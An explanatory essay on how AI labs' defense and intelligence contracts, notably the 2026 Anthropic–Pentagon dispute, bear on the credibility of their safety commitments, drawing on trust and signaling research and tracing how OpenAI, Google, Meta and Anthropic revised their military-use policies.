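# How Military and Intelligence Work Affects Trust in AI Labs' Safety Commitments

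## What labs promise, what they sell to the military, and what credibility means

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are the best-known American ones. Labs publish promises about how they will limit the harm their systems can do, and in July 2025 these four also signed contracts with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. Outsiders can check few of the promises, so researchers, officials and the public mostly have to decide how far to believe them. A lab's dealings with the military are some evidence they can use. It is an open question whether taking or refusing defense work changes how much they believe a lab's promises, and if so in which direction.

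The question became public in late February 2026. Anthropic was supplying its model, Claude, to the military under contracts that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that pick and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted the contracts to allow every lawful use. On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, as Anthropic later recounted, President Trump announced that Anthropic would be removed from all federal systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars its products from specified government work. Within hours, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had signed its own agreement to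 run models on classified networks. One federal judge has since found that the Pentagon acted illegally, while an appeals court in a separate case let the designation stand, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic differed less than it seems. Both wanted military work and claimed limits on it, but they disagreed over whether the contract had to include those limits even where the law would allow the use. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists OpenAI's three red lines, meaning uses that a lab says it will not permit under any contract. Two were close to Anthropic's, and the third covered high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Amodei's refusal opens with a list of Anthropic's military work and leaves room for fully autonomous weapons later. Amodei writes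 that they "may prove critical", but that current models are too unreliable to power them.

### Two kinds of safety commitment

A safety commitment is a public promise by a lab about what it will or will not do to prevent harm from its AI. Promises that bind customers, such as Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance, are called use restrictions. Anthropic kept its restrictions both in its contract terms and in safeguards inside Claude, Fortune (2026) reported. Enforcing a contract term depends on someone noticing a breach, whereas a model with the right safeguards can refuse a prohibited request immediately. For instance, the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

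Other promises bind the lab itself, including catastrophic-risk commitments, which cover testing, securing, delaying or withholding dangerous models. A lab usually sets these out in a document called a safety framework. Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model in the spring of 2026 is an example of what such commitments call for. The company said that Mythos was good at finding security holes in software, and at first gave access only to a set group of organizations that could use it to patch them. Such acts are hard to interpret from outside. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt guessed that this one was somewhere between proper caution and very good marketing.

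A company can keep one of the two kinds of promise and not the other. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra guardrails, to the general public. The government learned of a jailbreak (a way around the guardrails) and put export controls on the new models, and Anthropic shut off access. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports a claim by Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that Anthropic first refused to pull the model back. His department was fighting Anthropic in court for much of that year, so his account should be treated with some caution. If he is right, the lab that gave up Pentagon work over surveillance and weapons in February resisted withdrawing a compromised product in June. Those choices would not be contradictory, because keeping a use restriction can mean losing a customer, while keeping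 a catastrophic-risk commitment can mean losing a product launch and a lead over competitors, and a company may be willing to accept one loss and not the other.

Defense contracts also involve catastrophic risk. The 2025 contracts called for the labs to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", as quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group. The Pentagon was therefore paying partly for the labs' claimed skill at foreseeing the dangers of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts that they have this skill.

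### Credibility and its lookalikes

Credibility here means how far an audience believes that a lab will keep a commitment when doing so hurts its interests. A company reveals little by keeping a promise not to do something it never wanted to do. People therefore look for costly signals, which are acts that reveal an actor's real aims because an actor with other aims would not accept the losses involved. Losing Pentagon work over two exclusions may be one such signal.

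Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, offered an unusually pure credibility judgment in March 2026. OpenAI had announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its services under the new deal. "I don't believe that provision is in the contract," Carson told The Intercept (2026). Carson was not rating OpenAI's character or its software, only whether one stated promise was real. (Carson also co-founded a political committee that takes money from Anthropic, which is a reason for some care.)

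Most of what people say about labs is not about their credibility. Someone can dislike a lab and still expect it to keep its promises. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) repeats a senior Pentagon official's complaint about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "with him, it's ideological". The official plainly disliked Amodei, and the remark reads as contempt for the company. But it also suggests a rather firm belief that Anthropic would keep this particular promise, since someone who thinks a negotiator is ideological expects him not to give in.

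People who agree with a lab's stance often also trust the lab to keep to it, so agreement is easy to mistake for credibility. Fortune reported that more than 100 Google employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for limits like Anthropic's on military use of Google's Gemini models. These employees agreed with the limits, but their letter is weak evidence about whether they trusted Anthropic to keep them. If anything, it suggests that they did not take their own employer's restraint for granted. Similarly, someone who applauds Anthropic's refusal over surveillance and weapons may not expect the company to hold back a dangerous model when a rival is about to ship one.

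The quality of a lab's products is largely separate from its credibility. In September 2026 Michael told reporters that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok faster than either. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quoted another official, who said they pay for Claude privately and can do in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. Michael had good reason to praise the replacements, and the other official was mainly complaining about features that the government platform lacks. Neither was discussing whether labs keep their promises. Reliability does bear on credibility in Amodei's argument that today's models are not dependable enough to run weapons alone, but a reader can accept that argument on engineering grounds without trusting Anthropic.

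### What the military buys

"Military AI" covers work with very different stakes. Office tools are at the low end. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and ChatGPT and Grok joined it on August 31, 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that users draft planning and policy documents, handle logistics and fill out travel forms. The Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million users in the platform's first five months.

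Cyber work is harder to classify, because a model that finds holes in software helps defenders patch them and also helps attackers get in. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) mentions that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos in the spring of 2026 despite the ban on Anthropic. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning among the work Claude already did for national-security agencies. Claude also ran inside Maven, a military toolkit from the software company Palantir.

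In targeting support, a model helps people decide what to strike, and a person still gives the order. It is not public how much of this work the labs' models do. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military machine learning, took the 2025 contracts to mean that lab engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Fully autonomous weapons select and attack targets with no human in the loop. No US law forbids them, but Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that weapon designs leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

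Somebody who hears only that a lab "works with the Pentagon" may picture drones when the product fills out travel forms, or travel forms when the product is used in drones. The contracts add to the confusion because a single document covers work ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

The Pentagon grades its networks by Impact Level. Level 5 handles sensitive but unclassified data, Level 6 handles secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Classified deployment means running a model on secret government networks, where the lab may see little or nothing of its use. A lab that cannot see the queries cannot easily tell whether a customer is breaking its rules. OpenAI tries to address this by serving its models only from the cloud, running its own safety filters there and keeping security-cleared staff involved. Few outsiders can confirm how well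 this works.

The other term, the "any lawful use" or "all lawful purposes" clause, is contract language that lets the government use a model for every legal purpose. The Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026. The strategy gives officials 180 days to get such language into AI contracts, according to *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by the vendor Carahsoft. As Albergotti (2026) explained in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, a lab that accepted the clause could not impose its own view of acceptable use, whether on moral or technical grounds.

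Whether that is alarming depends on how much the law forbids. Amodei's main example is that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The rules can also change. A 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. But there is also a serious argument against labs imposing their own restrictions, and the Pentagon is not alone in making it. Khlaaf, who opposes loose safeguards, told The Intercept that letting private corporations make determinations in warfare is itself worrying, because those are obligations of the state. A person can therefore believe that a lab would keep its use restrictions and still think it should not be the one to impose them.

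### Which labs supply the Pentagon

The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), announced the first large awards to the labs in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Classified agreements followed in 2026. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) refers to a February agreement with xAI. The Department of War announced the largest batch on May 1 in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

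| Date | Companies | What the agreement covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 14, 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Prototype tools, up to $200 million each | CDAO |
| December 2025 | Google | Gemini on GenAI.mil (unclassified) | Vincent |
| February 2026 | xAI | Grok on classified systems | Warren |
| February 27, 2026 | OpenAI | Models on classified networks, by cloud only | OpenAI |
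| May 1, 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) | AI on Level 6 and 7 networks for "lawful operational use" | Department of War |

News reports differ on how many companies signed in May. The Pentagon's morning announcement named seven, the number given in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). Oracle joined a few hours later, making eight. Breaking Defense also reported that some of the companies were still settling details that day, so the deals were announced before all eight contracts were final.

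The May list also includes more than AI labs. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and Reflection, a startup, had not released a model to the public when Warren wrote in July. Of the four labs that won awards in 2025, all but Anthropic are on the list, with xAI included through SpaceX.

### Three audiences

Of the people who judge the labs, employees and AI researchers have the closest view of how a lab behaves. Staff read internal memos and attend meetings, and a lab has reason to worry about what they conclude. OpenAI spent months considering whether employees would accept ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, according to Albergotti. But employees' influence is limited. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a staff meeting in March 2026 that they might approve of one military action and oppose another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according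 to a transcript that Techdirt quotes from CNBC. Most employees also cannot see classified work, and researchers outside the labs have even less access. They can test the public version of a model, but the version the military runs may behave differently.

Some officials can judge a lab's promises better than others. Pentagon negotiators know what each lab asked for and what it gave up, which is about the best test of a promise available. Members of Congress don't have that information. In July 2026, Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the substance of the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" formula, and asked for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies terms that it had denied to Anthropic.

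The public sees less of the contracts than any other group does, and more of the publicity. Its information comes from company statements, news coverage and its own experience of using chatbots. Biddle and colleagues at The Intercept, a news site, had to sue to obtain more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. A government lawyer first confirmed that one of the OpenAI documents was the signed version, then said days later that it was not.

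## Theories of how defense work could raise or lower trust

Most people who judge a lab's promises cannot check them. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) addresses situations of this kind, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Several other theories from psychology and economics cover what makes people more or less willing to trust, and they have conflicting implications for defense work. None of the original studies involved AI labs. Researchers asked about job applicants, nuclear plants and genetically modified food, among other things, so applying their results to a Pentagon contract takes some guesswork.

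### Ability, benevolence and shared values

Mayer and colleagues trace trust to beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular area. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person doing the trusting, for reasons other than profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. A party can have any of these without the others, and a perceived lack of one can be enough to undermine trust.

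In the main field test, *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) studied employees for 14 months and found that their trust in top management rose after their employer introduced an appraisal system they considered more acceptable. The system seems to have raised trust by improving their views of management's ability, benevolence and integrity. This is better evidence than a one-off survey because the appraisal system changed during the study. But the finding may not apply to AI labs, because employees live with the results of their managers' decisions, while most people know a lab only from its products and the news.

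Defense work can strengthen some of the three beliefs and weaken others. Running models on classified networks suggests that a lab is able, but a lab that serves military users well may still be poor at testing a dangerous model. Whether a lab seems benevolent depends on who is judging. Anthropic's refusal offered some protection from mass surveillance to Americans but not to people abroad, and a Pentagon negotiator may have seen it as indifference to soldiers' needs.

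Integrity is the most awkward of the three because its definition includes approval of the principles. Two people can agree that Anthropic kept to its principles even when doing so hurt it, and the one who finds those principles unacceptable will still rate its integrity low. Trust in this sense therefore differs from credibility. Mayer and colleagues make a similar point with a boss who punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees can predict what this boss will do, so they keep bad news to themselves. The Pentagon official who called Amodei "ideological" was in a position similar to that of these employees.

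*Test of a trust and confidence model in the applied context* (Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, 2003) gives approval an even larger role. It separates trust, which rests on a sense that someone shares one's values, from confidence, which rests on past performance, and tests this model with a 2002 telephone survey of 1,313 Swiss residents about electromagnetic fields. An earlier survey of Zurich students, *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, found that a model based on shared values explained their views of pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener very well. *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) made the same distinction in a study of advice about risk. People's trust in an adviser's competence depended on how good the earlier advice had been, and their trust in the adviser's motives depended on how similar the adviser's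 values seemed to their own.

On this view, refusing a military contract wins trust from people who dislike military AI and loses it among people who think a company owes its government support, while accepting one does the reverse. Trust can shift in both groups without anyone learning whether the lab keeps its promises under pressure. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, mention that a correlation between trust and perceived shared values can also reflect causation in the other direction, so people who already trust a company may assume that it shares their values.

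### When a refusal is informative

Economists have a more exact account of when an act should change an observer's mind. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell productive workers from unproductive ones before hiring them. In his example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive worker y and the more productive worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

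A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − y*, and will skip it if that is less than 1, which happens when y* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, and will get the education if that is more than 1, which happens when y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive. If the requirement is below 1, everybody meets it and the employer can't tell the two groups apart.

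So an expensive act is not automatically a credible one. It has to be more expensive for the wrong type. A lost contract costs a committed lab the same revenue as an uncommitted one. If refusing the contract separates them, that is because the committed lab would lose something by accepting, such as staff who joined for its principles, or its leaders' peace of mind. (Spence counts psychic costs too.)

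Labs differ from Spence's job seekers in ways that weaken the signal. Spence assumed many applicants, each in the market too rarely to build a reputation. The few leading AI labs are constantly in the news, so a lab with no commitment to safety might turn down a contract to improve its image. Employers in the model also learn how productive their hires are and correct their beliefs. Someone who believes that labs that refuse contracts are safe may go years without learning whether that is true, because classified work is secret and the catastrophes that other promises concern have not happened. Spence adds that a trait can be a signal for some kinds of jobs and not for others, so it is unclear whether a lab that refuses surveillance work is also more likely to withhold a dangerous model. The 1973 paper is purely theoretical, and in a later chapter Spence listed measuring the size of signaling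 effects, "if any", as a separate research task.

### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose that an observer gives a lab a 50% chance of being truly committed to its use restrictions. The observer also thinks that committed labs would refuse a given contract 80% of the time and other labs 20% of the time. The lab refuses. The chance that it is committed is now

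(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, or 80%.

Suppose there are 100 labs, of which 50 are committed. If 40 of the committed labs and 10 of the others refuse, then 40 of the 50 labs that refuse are committed.

Now suppose that refusing also wins customers, as it appears to have done for Anthropic, and that uncommitted labs would therefore refuse 60% of the time. Forty committed labs still refuse, but so do 30 uncommitted ones. Forty out of 70 is 57%, so a refusal raises the observer's belief that a lab is committed by 7 points instead of 30. The new customers weaken the signal only if an uncommitted lab would have expected them when deciding whether to refuse. However, an observer who sees them arrive may well suspect that the lab did foresee them.

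Accepting defense work can also change observers' belief that a lab is committed to safety. Suppose 50 of 100 labs are committed, and 60% of the committed labs and 90% of the others accept. Then 30 committed labs and 45 others accept, so seeing a lab accept lowers the belief that it is committed from 50% to 40%. The drop is fairly small because most labs of either type accept. Only 20 committed labs and five others refuse, so seeing a lab refuse would raise the belief to 80%. When almost every lab accepts, observers should learn little from one more acceptance and a lot from a refusal.

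Two people who start with the same opinion of a lab can also reasonably change it in opposite directions after reading about the same contract. Someone who thinks conscientious companies feel a duty to help with national defense might reverse the acceptance figures, expecting 90% of committed labs to accept and 60% of the others. Acceptance would then raise that person's belief that the lab is committed from 50% to 60%.

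A refusal that persuades people a lab is serious about use restrictions may do much less to persuade them that it will keep its commitments on catastrophic risk. Suppose a lab that is serious about use restrictions has a 60% chance of keeping its catastrophic-risk commitments, and a lab that is not has a 40% chance. If a refusal raises people's confidence that the lab is serious from 50% to 80%, their confidence that it will keep those commitments should rise only from 50% to 56%. The true figures are unknown, but unless the two kinds of commitment are closely correlated, even a very convincing refusal should not much change expectations about how the lab will handle dangerous models.

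### Bad news, good news and prior beliefs

Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He and his colleagues had asked people how much each of 45 good or bad statements about the management of a nuclear plant would change their trust. Eiser and White reanalyzed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7 and found that the bad items had lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while the good items had raised it by 3.07. Falsified records lowered trust the most. Among the good items, a local board with authority to close the plant raised trust the most, and donations to local charities raised it the least.

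Slovic's explanation is that bad news usually comes as a definite incident, such as an accident or a lie, whereas good news is hard to tie to a particular event. For example, people don't think of a day of safe operation at a nuclear plant as an event. Similarly, nobody hears about it when a lab's model stays within its red lines on a classified network, though a breach would be a major story if it leaked.

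This asymmetry does not always hold. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views, and only people in the middle gave more weight to bad news simply because it was bad. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply, which found that both the type of news and people's initial trust mattered. Eiser and White found that good news about drug companies raised trust more than bad news lowered it. Their participants viewed drug companies less negatively than the nuclear industry.

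Prior beliefs can survive very bad news. Eiser and colleagues surveyed attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident and surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. If Chernobyl changed attitudes so little, a Pentagon contract is unlikely to transform the opinion of anyone who has already made up their mind about OpenAI or Anthropic. It could have more effect on undecided people, and most of the public has probably never thought much about any lab's promises.

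Eiser and White also compared single events with lasting policies. In a small follow-up study of nuclear plant managers, a good policy raised trust about twice as much as a good event (1.69 points against 0.83, on a scale up to 3), but a bad event lowered trust nearly as much as a bad policy. By analogy, a lab might gain more trust from a standing rule than from a dramatic refusal, and could then lose that trust through a single breach.

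### Hypocrisy, breaches and repair

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why people weigh good and bad news differently when judging integrity than when judging competence. Most people assume that someone with integrity behaves honestly everywhere, while someone without it behaves honestly when it pays or when others are watching. They therefore learn more about a person's integrity from one dishonest act than from one honest act. When judging competence, they give more weight to a single success than to a single failure, because a bad hitter rarely hits a home run but a good hitter often strikes out.

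Defense work can count as evidence about a lab's competence or its integrity. A working classified deployment is a technical achievement, so it should quickly improve the lab's reputation for competence. If the lab broke its word to get the contract, that should damage its reputation for integrity just as quickly. A refusal is weaker evidence than either of these because it is a single honest act, and people discount honest acts that benefit whoever does them. This discounting is roughly the psychological counterpart of the fall from 80% to 57% in the Bayesian example.

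A lab's earlier public statements can make a breach of its commitments worse. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites*, argue that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a behavior falsely signals that the speaker does not engage in it. In the first of their five studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 people read about characters who faced temptations such as doping or cheating in an exam. Condemning the behavior improved a character's reputation only when readers did not know how the character had behaved. In later studies, participants thought worse of hypocrites than of people who directly lied about their conduct. They largely forgave "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behavior but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves.

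Outsiders do not know how a lab behaves in classified work, so condemning surveillance or autonomous weapons should help its reputation most there, and being exposed as a hypocrite should hurt it most. A lab can protect itself by disclosing what it does. Amodei's list of Anthropic's existing military work, for example, left critics less to reveal. The disclosure has to cover the conduct in question, because participants in the fifth study did not forgive hypocrites who admitted an unrelated offense. Dong and colleagues (2021) add that perceived competence, even in an unrelated field, helps determine which hypocrites provoke outrage. They call this the "Calculating Hypocrites Effect". If the name is a fair guide, the technical reputation a lab gains from defense work could make a later breach look more deliberate.

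Making only modest, qualified promises could also lower trust in a lab. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants, in which some speakers declared that lying is never okay and then lied, while others said that it is sometimes okay and told equivalent lies. Participants often judged the flexible speakers more harshly, because they took the absolute statement as a better sign of future honesty even after the lie. The studies covered personal honesty, and Huppert and colleagues accept that hypocrisy may do more damage in other situations. Still, a promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons until it is reliable enough could inspire less trust than a flat ban, even one the lab later breaks, which would give labs an incentive to promise too much.

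The best response to a suspected breach of trust depends on the kind of breach. Kim and colleagues showed 200 students a video of a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Some students were told that the applicant had not known the tax rules, and others that the error was intentional. An apology generally repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was ignorance, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. The pattern held in a second experiment with 444 students, which added an official ruling of guilt or innocence. Worryingly, applicants who falsely denied an intentional error did hardly any worse on most measures than those who admitted it from the start.

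The incorrect tax return was the same in every version, so the explanation made the difference. A lab that loosens a rule on military use can similarly say that the old wording was clumsy or defend the change as a matter of principle. Labs with classified contracts may be unable to give either explanation. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) ran two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, to test the reply that one cannot confirm or deny an accusation. They concluded that this reply combines the worst parts of denial and apology, because it neither rejects guilt nor promises to do better. A lab could therefore lose trust by staying silent, even if it has an excellent legal reason to do so.

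### The argument that defense work lowers trust

Critics of defense work can combine these ideas into an argument like this:

1. Defense contracts bring a lab money and expose it to a customer that can punish it.
2. The lab weakened or abandoned a promise to get the work or to keep it.
3. A company that gives way to such pressure once will probably do so again.
4. People should therefore expect less of its other safety commitments.

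Labs do face pressure from the government. The 2025 awards were modest for companies of this size, but the government can do more than withhold payment, as the supply chain risk designation showed. Whether a lab gave in to that pressure has to be judged lab by lab. A company that never ruled out military work breaks no promise by accepting some, and a company that accepts it while keeping its limits has not given in.

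Kim and colleagues' account suggests that many people will expect one lapse to lead to others, but their evidence is about how observers think and doesn't show that the observers are right. The inference to other safety commitments is the weakest step, partly because the government does not always push for fewer precautions, as its response to the Fable 5 jailbreak showed. A lab that gives in to the government might drop a limit on surveillance one month and withdraw a dangerous model the next. Critics would need to show that the lab gives in to pressure in general, including from competitors, before the contract gave much reason to doubt its promises on catastrophic risk.

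### The argument that defense work raises trust

Supporters of defense work can start from the same contracts:

1. The Pentagon is a demanding customer, so winning its business is a sign of competence.
2. A lab that takes on unpopular work for national security is serious about how much is at stake in AI.
3. A supplier can influence how the military uses AI, while a lab that stays out leaves the decisions to companies with fewer limits.
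4. People should therefore expect more of its safety commitments.

Competence matters for safety because a lab has to know how to secure its models to keep a promise to do so, and it may learn this from work on classified networks. But all four labs won awards in July 2025, so an award could not show which of them was the most competent or careful.

The claim about seriousness has a similar problem. A lab that cares only about revenue would also accept paid defense work, so accepting it is weak evidence of seriousness unless the lab also lost something, such as employees who left in protest. Even then, an observer could conclude that the lab cares about national defense without concluding that it will honor its safety framework.

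The claim about influence is the strongest, but events support only half of it. OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon showed that one company's refusal does not keep AI away from the military. It did not show that suppliers have influence, and Anthropic was already a supplier when it insisted on its two exclusions and lost the work. To have influence, a lab must be hard to replace and able to see, at least partly, how the military uses its model. If a lab did make military AI safer, that would be a good reason to want it there, but it would not by itself be a reason to believe the lab's promises.

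### What each theory predicts

The table shows what the theories predict for each of the three audiences. These predictions are extrapolations, because none of the underlying studies involved AI labs, generals or defense contracts.

| Theory | Employees and AI researchers | Officials | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, benevolence, integrity (Mayer and colleagues) | Acceptance lowers trust where they find the work unacceptable, even if it shows skill | Acceptance suggests ability and goodwill to defense officials; refusal suggests less goodwill | Perceived integrity matters most, because people have little experience of the lab |
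| Signaling (Spence) | Refusal raises belief most among staff who can see what it cost | Negotiators learn from the terms a lab turned down; Congress sees too little to learn much | Refusal raises belief less once it seems to have paid off |
| Trust asymmetry and prior beliefs (Slovic; Poortinga and Pidgeon) | Little change among people with firm views of the lab | Supporters and critics of the lab both find confirmation | Undecided people react more to a bad story than to a good one |
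| Shared values (Siegrist and colleagues) | Refusal gains trust among opponents of military AI and loses it among supporters | Defense officials trust willing suppliers more; critics of the Pentagon trust them less | Opinion divides according to people's values |
| Hypocrisy as false signaling (Jordan and colleagues) | Sharp loss if the lab condemned the work and then took it quietly | Little loss among negotiators, who knew the terms and were not misled | Sharp loss if hidden work comes out; much less if the lab disclosed it |
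| Competence and integrity breaches (Kim and colleagues) | One broken promise outweighs several kept ones | A successful deployment quickly improves the lab's reputation for competence | After an alleged breach of principle, denial repairs more trust than apology |

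## How labs rewrote their published rules on military use

Critics who argue that defense work lowers trust need a case in which a lab weakened a promise to get that work. Labs' public rules are a good place to look because anyone can compare old and new versions. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all dropped or made exceptions to their limits on military use. A year later, in the same week that it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic loosened a separate promise about when it would stop building more powerful models.

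### OpenAI and Google drop their bans

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The replacement prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. The Decoder published screenshots of both versions. An army office using ChatGPT to process fuel orders would have broken the old rule on a plain reading, but probably not the new one.

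OpenAI did not announce the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) quotes a spokesperson, Niko Felix, who first said the change was part of a rewrite to make the page clearer. Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, but added in a later email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A fuller statement in Army Technology described the DARPA work as already under way and said it was unclear whether the old wording would have allowed it. So OpenAI may have changed the rule to fit a project it had already started. OpenAI received its Pentagon award 18 months after the rule change.

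Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new policy put legality ahead of safety. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought it allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as the work did not count as weapons development in a narrow sense. The old ban may have had little effect, though. In 2023 OpenAI declined to say whether it would enforce the ban, and some custom chatbots on its site suggested that military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

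Google had made its promise much more prominently. In June 2018 it published a set of AI principles, which it called "concrete standards". Days earlier, AP reported, Google had confirmed that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, which involved analyzing drone footage for the military and had drawn protests from employees. The principles listed four kinds of technology Google would not design or deploy, including weapons, other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". They did not ban all military work, and in the same post Google promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

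On February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole 2018 list. Its new principles, quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), call for "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the technology in line with what users want, Google's responsibilities to society and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google had used that last phrase in the 2018 list to rule out a category of technology altogether, but in the new principles it is one consideration among several.

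Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the update in a blog post. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. This is a serious argument for supplying a democratic country's military, but it does not explain why Google needed to drop a ban on surveillance that violates international norms. According to Fortune (2025), the post did not mention the pledges Google had removed. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that the closest it came was a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, called the change a broken promise. Google received its own Pentagon award five months later, and Gemini was on GenAI.mil by the end of the year.

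### Meta and Anthropic make exceptions

Meta and Anthropic kept their general bans but exempted chosen customers. Meta lets people download its Llama models under a policy that prohibits military use, warfare and espionage. In November 2024 it announced an exception for US defense and national security agencies and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta argued that this would support American security and help American open models compete with Chinese ones. Days earlier, news outlets had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a tool on an older Llama model. A company has little power to enforce a usage policy once people can run the model on their own computers, so the exception mainly changed which uses Meta approved.

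Anthropic put its exception for governments in the policy itself. The *Usage Policy* (2024), in effect from June 6 of that year, bans designing weapons and tracking people without their consent, including through "battlefield management applications". But it also allows Anthropic to agree different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. In a separate announcement, Anthropic said it had so far allowed selected agencies to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The bans on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied.

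The exceptions initially covered only models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the less strict of the two sets of safeguards that Anthropic had defined in detail for catastrophic risks, so a more dangerous model would not have qualified automatically. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude within Palantir's software on classified networks. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. These models refuse less often when working with classified material.

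Anthropic had already allowed itself to make exceptions, so it could take this work without repealing a ban. However, outsiders could no longer tell from the public policy what a government customer was allowed to do.

| Date | Lab | What changed | Reason given | Defense work before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed "military and warfare" from its banned uses; kept a ban on weapons | Clarity, then room for national security work | DARPA project already under way; Pentagon award in July 2025 |
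| June 2024 | Anthropic | Allowed selected agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis | Governments' particular missions and legal powers | Palantir partnership in November 2024; Claude Gov in June 2025; Pentagon award in July 2025 |
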